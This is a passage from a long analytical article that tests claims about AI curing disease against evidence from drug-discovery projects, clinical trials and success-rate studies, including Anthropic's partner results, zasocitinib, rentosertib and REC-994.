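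Hassabis gives no date for the virtual cell. In a talk at Stanford, transcribed by McDowell (2026), he said he expected human-level general AI in 2030, give or take a year, and hoped to cut drug discovery from years to months or even weeks. He was speaking only of discovery, which supports the narrower reading of what he said in India. He also complained that some other AI leaders were "way too certain" in their pronouncements.

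That caution is in tension with his 2025 estimate that AI might solve all disease within a decade. He may still hold that view. CEO Interviews' description of its June 2026 video, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), says he believes AI will help cure every disease in that time, although the wording is the publisher's.

Hassabis's company, Isomorphic Labs (2026), announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, partly to move its first programmes towards clinical trials. A week later, WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026) reported that the company had yet to test a drug in people. If a trial began in 2027 and clinical testing took the usual 8 to 10 years, approval would come between 2035, when the decade in Hassabis's estimate ends, and 2037.

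At Stanford he also hoped that the cost of developing a drug would fall from billions of dollars to tens of millions. Faster discovery alone could not achieve that for an osteoporosis drug, because a single Phase 3 trial costs at least $500 million.

### Amodei's remark about a cliché

When Amodei said in August 2026 that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché, he was describing how it sounded to the public, not how likely it was to come true. In the full passage, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Amodei was answering people who blamed public distrust of AI on AI leaders' warnings about its dangers. He argued that people had been suspicious of companies, governments and the technology industry for decades, and that the cheerful marketing campaign some wanted from Anthropic would not change their minds. He gave the promise to cure cancer as an example of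 a message that no longer worked.

Hassabis had made a similar point at Stanford, saying the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer". Both men treated a cure as something their industry had yet to deliver. Three months after his post, Amodei repeated the promise in a video for investors.

### What must be true for the ten-year date

Amodei's timeline depends on several premises, and if any one of them is false, the diseases he named will not be cured within the decade. Most of these premises can be tested against evidence.

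| Premise | Can evidence test it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives by about 2028 | Yes | See whether AI can run long biology projects as well as the best scientists |
| It makes major discoveries about ten times as often | Partly | Count new methods, though people will disagree about which are major |
| Laboratories can keep up with it | Yes | Measure how many experiments they complete, and how fast |
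| Another 50 to 100 years of ordinary research would have ended these diseases | No | Past trends are only a guide |
| The new treatments work far better than today's | Yes | Measure their benefit in trials |
| Testing and approval take about a year per attempt | Yes | Measure the time taken, which also depends on laws and budgets |
| The treatments reach nearly everyone who needs them | Yes | Count patients treated, new cases and deaths |
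| A disease can be a "relic of the past" while some cases remain | No | This depends on what the phrase means |

Hassabis's version also needs computer models of cells accurate enough to replace most exploratory experiments. Researchers can test their accuracy by comparing the models' predictions with laboratory results.

The time allowed for human testing makes the largest difference. Suppose powerful AI arrives in late 2028, eight years before Amodei's deadline. He allows about a year for each drug and "a few tries" to get it right. Three tries in a row would take three years, leaving five for the underlying discoveries. If clinical testing still took 8 to 10 years, a drug would have to enter its first human trial almost as soon as powerful AI existed, leaving no time for a second try.

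## What has AI sped up in drug discovery so far?

AI has shortened several steps before human trials, some from weeks to days and others from hours to minutes. The clearest gains are in designing molecules and handling documents. Working out what causes a disease has changed much less. Greg Meyers, the technology chief of the drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb, says in McKinsey's *Bristol Myers Squibb CDTO Greg Meyers on biopharma's AI-enabled future* that running experiments a hundred times faster "does not necessarily yield a working drug".

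Estimates for the whole industry are rough. The Next Web's *AI can screen 15 million molecules in a day* (2026) puts the time saved in early discovery at 30 to 40%, and says AI can cut the time to a preclinical candidate from three or four years to 13 to 18 months, a reduction of half to almost three quarters. Executives often give no numbers. BioSpace quotes Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, on "substantial acceleration" and AstraZeneca's Pam Cheng on "measurable efficiencies".

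Individual projects are easier to check. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (27 October 2026) has the largest set of results, covering its six partners and its own drug programmes. The partner results below come from 龙's detailed account, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Anthropic and its partners reported these figures about their own work.

### Choosing a target

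Software that helps choose a target uses published papers, genetic data and measurements from patients' tissue to rank proteins that may drive the disease, with reasons for each. Biologists then have to block or remove the chosen protein in cells and animals to see whether the disease changes.

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system of several AI agents, has produced ideas that passed this kind of first test. According to McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops*, it proposed new uses and combinations of drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several of them selectively killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also suggested new targets for liver fibrosis. In another project, its explanation of how genes for antimicrobial resistance spread matched laboratory findings that researchers had not yet published, which is good evidence of reasoning because Co-Scientist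 could not have copied the answer from a paper. But a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may fail to reach them in a patient, or harm healthy tissue at the dose needed.

The Column Group, an investment firm that works with Anthropic, is setting up a company called Pleiades to run many drug programmes with small teams. Pleiades has built a tool on Claude for assessing whether a drug target is worth pursuing, and has used it on 45 target-disease pairs. That count doesn't measure how often the tool is right, which could take years to find out because a mistaken choice of target may not show up until Phase 2. SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* describes real progress in protein and antibody design, but says models of the causes of disease are still at an early stage.

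### Designing molecules

For this step, the AI starts with the target's three-dimensional shape and a description of what the molecule should do. It generates possible molecules, predicts how well each would fit the target, and discards those with poor predicted fits. Chemists then make the remaining molecules and test whether they bind.

Novartis used generative AI in late 2025 to look for a treatment for Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that destroys brain cells. The team wanted a "molecular glue degrader", a molecule that makes a harmful protein stick to the cell's disposal machinery. The molecule also had to pass from the blood into the brain, which most drugs can't do. The Next Web reports that the AI designed 15 million possible compounds and the team made about 60 of them. The team is now improving one promising scaffold, the core structure on which chemists build variants.

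Nobody could have made 15 million compounds by hand, so that number is a poor measure of the benefit of using AI. A better comparison would be with 60 compounds that experienced chemists picked without AI, but The Next Web doesn't report one.

Anthropic's protein design experiment has a clearer baseline. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed minibinders, small proteins that bind to a target protein. Claude received a long prompt, research papers and access to publicly available protein design models. It then chose where on each target to bind, ran the design models in various combinations and selected 30 designs per target in each round. People approved its access requests and kept the computers running but gave no further scientific advice. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience,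 made and tested the proteins.

Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic puts the typical rate at 10 to 15%, based on a public database of protein designs. When Mythos Preview worked on all its targets together for 48 hours, 26.7% of its designs bound, compared with 22.6% for Opus 4.8. Its rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time in 24-hour sessions. Human specialists usually need days or weeks to run the same kinds of design software.

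The saving in time is more certain than the improvement in the success rate. Some targets are much easier than others, and the share of Claude's designs that bound their target ranged from none to 90%. The average therefore depends on which targets the researchers choose, and Anthropic mostly chose well-studied ones that the field uses as benchmarks. RBX1, a protein for which Adaptyv Bio had held a design competition, allows a fairer comparison. On that target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the participants', and its top-ranked design beat the winning entry.

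Claude also failed in ways that are hard to predict. None of its 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, was confirmed to bind. Mythos Preview found nothing that bound to TNFα, the inflammation protein that the drug Humira blocks. The generally weaker Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic does not know why.

Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are not a standard type of drug. Even for standard types, a molecule that binds tightly to its target is only a first step. Laboratory tests of the designs still take weeks.

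Two of Anthropic's partners tested whether their designs also changed how cells behave. One of them, Generate Biomedicines, wants to extend CAR-T therapy from blood cancers to solid tumours. Six of its scientists used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to redesign a key stretch of the genetic instructions that the therapy adds to a patient's immune cells. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells carrying it made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour. In laboratory tests, these cells also killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer.

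Divergence Labs is developing a food allergy drug intended to strip IgE, the antibody that triggers allergic reactions, off immune cells instead of only neutralising IgE in the blood. Claude turned this aim into a detailed plan and generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, almost without help. Early screening found three that bind IgE and 20 that remove it from immune cells. Three of those 20 worked better than the current standard drug, though so far only in the laboratory.

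### Making molecules and testing them

AI can plan experiments and interpret the results, but people or machines still have to run them. BigHat Biosciences, which combines AI with an automated laboratory, tested about 1,010 variants of its drug molecules in roughly ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers reexamined the raw data and changed both the experiments and the measures they used to judge the variants.

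The best version bound more than ten times as tightly as before. A second molecule, aimed at cancer cells, withstood temperatures 18°C higher, and a third clumped more than 100 times more slowly. The last two improvements matter because an antibody that falls apart or clumps is hard to store and inject. But the figures include no comparison between BigHat's team and one working without Claude, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI.

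Chemists also have to check that they have made the right compound and that it is pure. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 one sample's raw files from two standard instruments. One uses nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which helps to identify a molecule by its hydrogen atoms, and the other measures purity and molecular mass. Claude analysed both sets of files at once, finishing in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, and the contract laboratory's figure was 96.33%.

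Claude was slower than the laboratory's staff at processing NMR spectra, which took them only about two minutes each by hand, according to the laboratory's records. But it can save chemists' attention and days of waiting for someone to write the report. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample, and the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement.

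In another project, 金融界 reports, Claude helped Anthropic's researchers purify vaults in 90 minutes instead of about three days. Vaults are large, hollow protein particles found in human cells. Scientists discovered them in 1986 and still do not know their function. Faster purification lets researchers run more experiments, but someone still has to think of an experiment that would reveal what vaults do.

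An employee of the Chinese AI drug company XtalPi told 刘 that predicting molecules no longer holds the industry back, but laboratories still have to make and test them. The employee also said that companies such as Anthropic lack good experimental data of their own. Anthropic has begun to address both problems. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had opened a laboratory and moved beyond tests on computers.

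### Preparing manufacture and paperwork

Before testing a drug in people, a company has to show that it can make the drug reliably, which generates thousands of pages of records. At Enveda, another of Anthropic's partners, manufacturing chemists spent up to 75% of their time on documents. Enveda now feeds its manufacturing records to Claude, which marks possible problems for people to check.

In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven that they had missed. Human review time fell 89%, from more than 25 hours to less than three. This is one of the better comparisons because people and Claude checked the same documents. But 11 problems are too few to prove that Claude is reliable. A tool that caught only 76% of such problems would still find all 11 about one time in 20 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

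Enveda has encouraged other drug developers to reuse its AI checker for manufacturing records, according to Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026). Quality reviewers still have to deal with the problems it flags.

Claude also drafted two important regulatory documents for Enveda. One took four hours, compared with about three months for people doing similar work. This probably exaggerates the saving, because the three months would normally include other work and waiting for colleagues' comments, and people still have to check Claude's draft.

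Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to analyse plans for early human trials and estimate their chances of success. Michael Pourdehnad, who leads its early clinical development in blood cancers and cell therapy, said a single prompt produced a complete first analysis, which he estimated would normally take people several days. The accuracy of Claude's estimates will become clear only as the trials finish.

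OpenAI is working on similar tasks. On 20 October it announced the purchase of Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents help to coordinate drug projects. 刘 reports that the agents track experiments, work out how a manufacturing delay would affect a clinical trial, and help the team change its plans. OpenAI is combining them with GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. Much of the time these agents might save is time when research has stopped because one team is waiting for another.

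### A drug company with one employee

Mithril Medicine, a drug company that Anthropic bought in July 2026, had only one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes how he worked with 11 outside laboratories and part-time scientific advisers, using money from the investment firm Atlas Venture. Tranbarger chose the direction of the research and judged the results. Claude helped to plan experiments, organised data, kept track of contracts and drafted emails.

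Mithril was developing treatments for two rare inherited diseases that break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Its treatment is an antibody that acts as a bridge, with one end attaching to the muscle cell and the other to the surrounding tissue. For one of the diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, Mithril went from the idea to early results in mice in less than 18 months.

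Mice given the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice, and some other measures of muscle strength also doubled. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group. The deaths alone are weak evidence of a benefit, because if the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the treatment's favour about 14% of the time. The improvement in strength makes a real effect more likely, but testing in mice is only a first step.

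The time Mithril saved is harder to estimate. Anthropic expects human trials to begin in late 2028 at the earliest, more than two years after it bought the company. Going from the idea to the first human trial would then take roughly three and a half years, well within the 2 to 6.5 years that Merck Manuals gives for ordinary early development. The saving in staff is clearer, because one person and an AI model did much of the coordination that would normally need a team. The 11 laboratories still did the experiments.

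Cheaper coordination could make it practical to work on diseases with few patients. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Anthropic plans early preclinical work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable, partly to learn how to improve its tools. Anthropic has also bought Coefficient Bio for $400 million, according to BioSpace's *Lilly, BMS, Incyte strike deals to keep biopharma's AI integration rolling*, but the companies have not disclosed which diseases Coefficient works on.

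### When an agent builds on its own mistake

Anthropic wants Claude to handle longer stretches of research without supervision. In June 2026 it launched Claude Science, which connects the databases, laboratory tools and computing power researchers use. At the launch, Zubair Jandali, who leads the company's commercial work in healthcare, said that "Claude can run the work — not help with it, not accelerate it" (MedCity News, 2026).

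An agent that runs the work may also build on its own mistakes. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) reports a case that began with a routine question about whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The AI chemistry agent made a small mistake and kept going. An early answer can determine which tools an agent uses next and what evidence it considers. Later steps may agree with one another because they all depend on the same error.

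Long tasks make this more likely. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without a mistake.

Agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. In Anthropic's chemistry experiment, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared from the NMR spectrum after a follow-up test. It then checked its work and found that only two had. It could catch the error because it had the raw data. Those data would not have helped it catch a mistake about a side effect they did not cover.

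### Vertex's test of 50 AI companies

Vertex had a far worse experience with AI, if Jeff Leiden is right that about 50 AI companies worked through its 10,000 compounds without producing a working drug. The account in 金融界 leaves out when this happened, what exactly the companies had to do, and what would have counted as success, so the result is hard to interpret.

Fifty failures would damage the AI companies' claims much more if a "working drug" meant a molecule that worked in cells or mice than if it meant an approved medicine. Clinical testing alone takes 8 to 10 years, so failure to produce an approved medicine was almost guaranteed.

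It also matters whether the companies were choosing from Vertex's compounds or using the data to design new ones. If they were choosing, they could only find a drug that was already there. By the European industry figure, one or two of every 10,000 laboratory substances become medicines. If Vertex's compounds were typical and the number of good ones varied by chance, a set of 10,000 would have a 14% to 37% chance of containing none (e⁻² to e⁻¹). In that case, all 50 companies would fail, however good their software was. But Vertex's compounds may not have been typical. Its chemists could have collected unusually promising ones, or already removed the best.

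The test's date matters because the tools have changed quickly. A test from 2022 would be weak evidence of what agents like those that designed Anthropic's minibinders in 2026 can do. A test from this year would be better evidence, but it still wouldn't compare AI with people, because Leiden does not say how well a team of chemists did with the same data.

The exercise supports his narrower complaint that AI companies promised Vertex more than they delivered, but it cannot show that AI is unable to help find drugs. It is compatible with the successes at Anthropic's partners, where scientists set the goals and laboratories tested the results. A more informative test would give AI companies and human chemists the same data and the same target, and define success in advance. An outside laboratory would then test the molecules without knowing who chose them.

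### What the results measure

| Project | Main result | Compared with | Who made the measurement or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novartis, Huntington's disease | 15 million designs, about 60 made | No baseline given | Novartis |
| Anthropic, minibinders | About 27% of designs bound | 10–15% in a public database | Two outside companies |
| Generate Biomedicines | About 10 times as many receptors | Standard genetic design | Generate and Anthropic |
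| Divergence Labs | Three designs removed IgE better | Current standard drug | Divergence and Anthropic |
| BigHat Biosciences | Binding more than 10 times as tight | Earlier versions of the molecule | BigHat and Anthropic |
| Enveda | 89% less time spent on review | People reviewing the same pages | Enveda and Anthropic |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | First analysis from a single prompt | Several days of human work | A company executive |
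| Mithril Medicine | Grip strength about doubled | Untreated mice | Mithril and its outside laboratories |

These projects measured speed, binding, cell behaviour or document handling, and only Mithril's result comes from living animals. None measured whether patients got better. 刘 likewise says the partner results do not show that AI raises a drug's chance of success in human trials.

The 72% of candidates that fail in Phase 2 had mostly done well on measurements like these. Their developers had found molecules that bound to the target, seen encouraging results in animals and completed the paperwork for a human trial. If AI produces more candidates of the same quality, companies will have more to test, but the same share will fail.

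## How have AI-discovered drugs done in human trials?

AI has contributed to medicines already on sale, but no drug whose target and molecule both came from AI has reached the market. The FDA's approval records don't classify medicines by whether AI helped to find them, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a software vendor's survey of the field. Analysts therefore use their own definitions of "AI-discovered", which can mean that software chose the target, designed the molecule, or matched an old drug to a new disease. In one cancer treatment, software picks a different set of targets for every patient.

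| What the software did | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched an old drug to a new disease | Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | Approved by the FDA in 2022 |
| Helped to design a molecule for a known target | Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Chose the target and designed the molecule | Rentosertib, for lung scarring | In Phase 3 |
| Chooses each patient's tumour targets | Intismeran, for melanoma | Phase 3 trial met its endpoints |

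### Has the FDA already approved an AI drug?

On the broadest definition, which includes existing drugs for which AI found a new use, an AI-discovered drug won approval in 2022. People had chosen baricitinib's target and made the molecule years earlier, and it was already an arthritis pill when the British company BenevolentAI searched in early 2020 for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19. The company's software searched a large map of published links between drugs, proteins and diseases, and picked out baricitinib as a drug that could calm inflammation and might also keep the virus out of lung cells. Large trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in May 2022.

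Analysts who leave out such matches find no approvals. IntuitionLabs reports that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Scientific Computing World also found none that had completed trials and reached patients.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, could change that within months. The FDA has begun a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

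People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. IntuitionLabs traces it to work that Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began around 2016, using a method called free energy perturbation. The method simulates changing a few atoms in a molecule that binds to the target protein, then calculates from the physical forces between atoms whether the new version would bind more tightly. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from thousands of known protein structures. Nimbus also chose a target, the immune protein TYK2, that other researchers had already validated. Zasocitinib therefore counts as AI-discovered if any computational design is enough, but not if the definition requires machine learning or a target that AI chose.

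Kazimi (2026), in *Evolving Drug Discovery*, calls some of these distinctions useful but cares more about whether the tools move the right molecules forward. As chief executive of Nimbus, he has an interest in the answer. Still, zasocitinib does well by his standard. Takeda compared the drug with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two large Phase 3 trials. Zasocitinib met the main endpoints and all 44 ranked secondary ones, Dermatology Times (2026) reports. About 25% to 33% of patients had completely clear skin, and more than 90% of those who responded kept the benefit through week 60, according to AJMC (2026).

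Takeda also tested zasocitinib directly against deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, attributed the gap in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* to differences in how selectively the drugs act on TYK2 and how long they block an inflammatory signal.

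Since both drugs act on TYK2, the advantage must come from the molecule or its dose. The trial is therefore the best evidence so far that computational design can contribute to a better medicine, although it doesn't show how much the software contributed and how much Nimbus's chemists did. It provides no evidence that software can choose a good target. Zasocitinib also doesn't cure psoriasis, since patients take it every day to control the disease.

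### Success rates up to 2023

One successful drug can't show whether AI improves the odds of success in human trials. Jayatunga and colleagues tried to measure those odds in a 2024 study that people in the field still quote. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney research, they searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. Their broad definition included molecules and vaccines that AI discovered, old drugs that it matched to new diseases, and drugs aimed at targets it found.

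In Phase 1 trials, 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded, or 87.5%. The historical Phase 1 success rate is between 40% and 65%, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, a review of AI in cancer research. In Phase 2, 4 of 10 AI-discovered drugs succeeded.

The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, 21 or more of 24 drugs would succeed only about 1.3% of the time. The Phase 2 result is much weaker evidence. At Chancellor's industry-wide rate of 28%, four or more of ten drugs would succeed about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true Phase 2 rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have considerably lowered or raised the odds of success.

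If pass rates at the other stages stayed at Chancellor's figures, an 87.5% pass rate in Phase 1 would raise a candidate's overall chance of approval from 6.7% to about 12.4%. But the later rates might fall, because a company that keeps more of its weak drugs after Phase 1 may only be postponing their failure to Phase 2.

There are several possible reasons for the good Phase 1 results:

- AI may produce better-behaved molecules. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase 1 results depend mostly on the molecule, while Phase 2 results depend on the biology of the disease.
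- AI companies may have chosen easier projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Andreas Bender and colleagues that most of these drugs rely on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.
- The data may flatter the companies. Much of the information came from the companies themselves, and they used the "AI-discovered" label inconsistently, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*.

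With so few drugs, the success rate also depends on how each one is classified. The AI company Exscientia and the drugmaker Sumitomo developed DSP-1181 together to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. They stopped after Phase 1 even though the drug had a good safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. An analyst could count it as a success because it was safe or as a failure because it didn't go on to Phase 2. In a group of 24, reclassifying one drug changes the success rate by about four percentage points.

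Boston Consulting Group, whose staff led the study, read the results hopefully. Jayanth wrote in the firm's notice of the study, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, that benefits "are beginning to manifest in clinical trials". That is a reasonable reading of the Phase 1 figures, but the ten drugs in Phase 2 are too few to support it there.

More drugs have entered trials since then. An analysis presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's 2026 meeting counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered trials, IntuitionLabs reports. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. Those eight are 6.8% of the total, but this is not a success rate, because the 117 include drugs still in testing. The 2024 study, whose data ended in 2023, had already counted ten drugs with Phase 2 results, so the two analyses must have used different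 definitions or covered different diseases.

### The "disappointingly limited" verdict of 2026

In a peer-reviewed Perspective published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026, lead author Bender and colleagues called the evidence of AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". A Perspective argues a position, so the phrase is the researchers' judgement of the evidence, not a new success rate for AI drugs.

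*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz and colleagues, 2026) modelled the effect of equivalent AI-driven improvements in speed, cost or the chance of success at different points in drug development. Improving success in human trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. Yet much of the work on AI goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data for that task are plentiful.

Chancellor's rates partly explain the model's result. If the other rates stayed the same, eliminating Phase 1 failures would roughly double the number of approvals, while eliminating Phase 2 failures would multiply it by more than three and a half.

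The paper also contrasts the more than one million known molecules that act on biological targets with the thousands of marketed drugs. AI could add a great many such molecules without adding many marketed drugs. Earlier advances give some reason to expect this. Shaywitz notes that genomics, proteins made by genetic engineering and fast automated testing were all important, but none obviously made the industry as a whole more productive.

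Optimists can reply that drugs take about a decade to test, so few AI drugs could have finished by now. The researchers anticipated this reply, pointing out that many of AI's proponents had promised to shorten those timelines meaningfully (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*). That is a fair criticism of the promises, but the lack of approved drugs is only weak evidence about how well the drugs work.

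Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a long-running blog about drug discovery, doubted that the available data were good enough. In his discussion of the paper, he wrote that researchers do not know how to clean up and categorise the data for machine learning, and "honestly, we don't even know if it can be" done. If he is right, collecting more data of the same kind won't solve the problem.

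### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the strongest test so far of AI-led discovery, because software both chose its target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine is developing it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The company's software analysed several kinds of molecular data from patients' tissue and identified the protein TNIK as a new target for the disease.

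A generative adversarial network then generated molecules to block TNIK. One program in the network produces molecules while another is trained to distinguish them from real examples, which pushes the first to make more realistic ones. Insilico combined the network with reinforcement learning, which rewards the software for molecules with the desired properties. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, the work from choosing a target to refining the molecule took about 18 months, when it typically takes four to five years.

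Human testing has taken much longer. Rentosertib entered Phase 1 in 2021, and Insilico gave the drug to its first Phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026.

Between those dates, Insilico ran a Phase 2a trial, a small early test of efficacy, with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. It randomly assigned each patient to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients tolerated the drug well. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, IntuitionLabs reports.

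The averages are imprecise because the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17. The 95% confidence interval was about 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for the placebo. The two averages differ by 119 millilitres. Combining the two intervals gives a rough 95% range of −11 to 248 millilitres for that difference, so the trial does not quite rule out that the drug has no effect.

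Picking the best of three doses also tends to exaggerate a benefit, because the group that does best has often been lucky as well. But patients did better on larger doses, as researchers would expect if the drug worked. The result justified a larger trial but did not show that rentosertib works.

Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients in Phase 3. If half of them took the drug and the results varied about as much as in Phase 2a, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would shrink from about 130 millilitres to about 45, so a benefit of 119 millilitres would be clear. A longer trial would probably increase the variation between patients, but also give a real benefit more time to build up.

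Even a clear success would be limited evidence about AI in general, because it would be one drug from one company. But it would be the first Phase 3 confirmation that software can identify a new target and design a molecule that helps patients by acting on it.

### REC-994 and other failures

Recursion's REC-994, a drug for cerebral cavernous malformation, passed its safety test but did not show a clear benefit. In this disease, clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed and cause seizures or strokes. To find a treatment, researchers switched off a gene linked to the disease in human blood vessel cells. Image-analysis software compared these cells with healthy ones under the microscope and identified known compounds, including REC-994, that made the diseased cells look healthier. This was closer to matching an old compound to a new disease, since the software neither chose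 a target nor designed a molecule.

Recursion tested two doses against a placebo in 62 patients for a year. Fortune (2025) reports that the results, released in September 2024, showed that the drug was safe but gave little evidence that it worked. Recursion's shares fell by more than 10%. Brain scans showed hints of benefit at the higher dose, but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025. The trial was too small to exclude a modest effect, but it shows that a compound can make cells look healthier without producing a clear improvement in patients.

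Other AI companies have had similar disappointments. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a possible treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the drug did not get beyond an early trial. BenevolentAI, which had successfully identified baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, cut its workforce after its lead drug failed.

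Some cancellations are weaker evidence that a drug doesn't work. Exscientia stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that the approach had limited effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a critical review of the field. Trials had not shown that Exscientia's own molecule failed, but the company no longer had enough confidence in the approach.

Most drugs fail, so a list of failed AI drugs can't show that they do worse than others. A list of promising AI drugs has the opposite bias. *Computer-aided drug discovery* includes such a list, with a warning that it isn't evidence of better success rates. All the listed programmes also relied on extensive work by chemists and on laboratory experiments.

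### A cancer vaccine made for each patient

AI has a different role in intismeran autogene, a treatment Merck and Moderna are developing together. Doctors call it a cancer vaccine, although it treats people who already have the disease. They remove a patient's tumour, and a laboratory compares its genes with those of the patient's healthy cells to find mutations that exist only in the cancer. An algorithm then predicts which of the resulting abnormal protein fragments the patient's immune system is most likely to recognise. Moderna makes a strand of mRNA with instructions for up to 34 of them. After an injection, the patient's cells produce the fragments, which train the immune system to attack any cancer cells that carry them.

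A Phase 2 trial tested the vaccine in 157 people who had undergone surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer, and were at high risk of it returning. Some received the vaccine with Merck's existing drug Keytruda, and others received Keytruda alone. After about three years, the risk of recurrence or death was 49% lower with the combination than with Keytruda alone (95% confidence interval, 9% to 71%).

By mid-September 2026 the companies had announced that a Phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, had met its endpoints. Patients who received the vaccine with Keytruda lived longer without their cancer returning, and longer without it spreading to distant parts of the body, than those who received Keytruda alone. Both results matter to patients, but neither shows by itself that the treatment helps them live longer overall or cures them.

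Primack and Rychlewski suggest that this may be the most notable late-stage use of AI, but they distinguish choosing targets for an individual from developing a drug. The AI's task is narrow, though nobody could make the vaccine without some way of choosing among a tumour's mutations. The trial didn't measure how much the algorithm helped, which would require another group of patients whose vaccines contained fragments chosen in a simpler way.

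### Results from older software

Most of these results come from old software. In 2015, researchers published the cell-image search that found REC-994. Work on zasocitinib began around 2016, and Insilico had designed rentosertib by 2021, when it entered its first human trial. All of this work predates ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022. The agents that designed Anthropic's minibinders in 2026 have no record in human trials.

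Isomorphic Labs has no clinical results either, because it had still not begun a human trial in early December 2026, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarises. The lack of results doesn't suggest that its molecules fail, but it does mean that Isomorphic's approach is untested in patients, despite AlphaFold's success at predicting protein shapes.

The age of the software weakens arguments on both sides. Researchers found REC-994 in a search more than a decade ago, so its failure is weak evidence about what current models can do. Jayatunga's Phase 2 figure has the same limitation, because it covers only drugs with results by 2023. Optimists can't credit current AI with zasocitinib either, because its designers relied on physics simulations. If its success shows that older computational methods were already useful, the industry's recent success rates may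 already include some of the benefit people expect from AI.

Newer models design molecules faster and more accurately, but design may also be the wrong step to improve. REC-994 raised no safety problems but failed to show a clear benefit. A better-designed molecule would help with that only if the original had been too weak or had failed to reach the right cells.

The delay will continue as AI improves. Rentosertib took about five years to get from its first human trial to its first Phase 3 patient. At that pace, a drug designed by current AI that enters human trials in 2027 would start Phase 3 in about 2032. By then, its developers will have much better software than the version that designed it.

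## Can AI predict which drugs will work in people?

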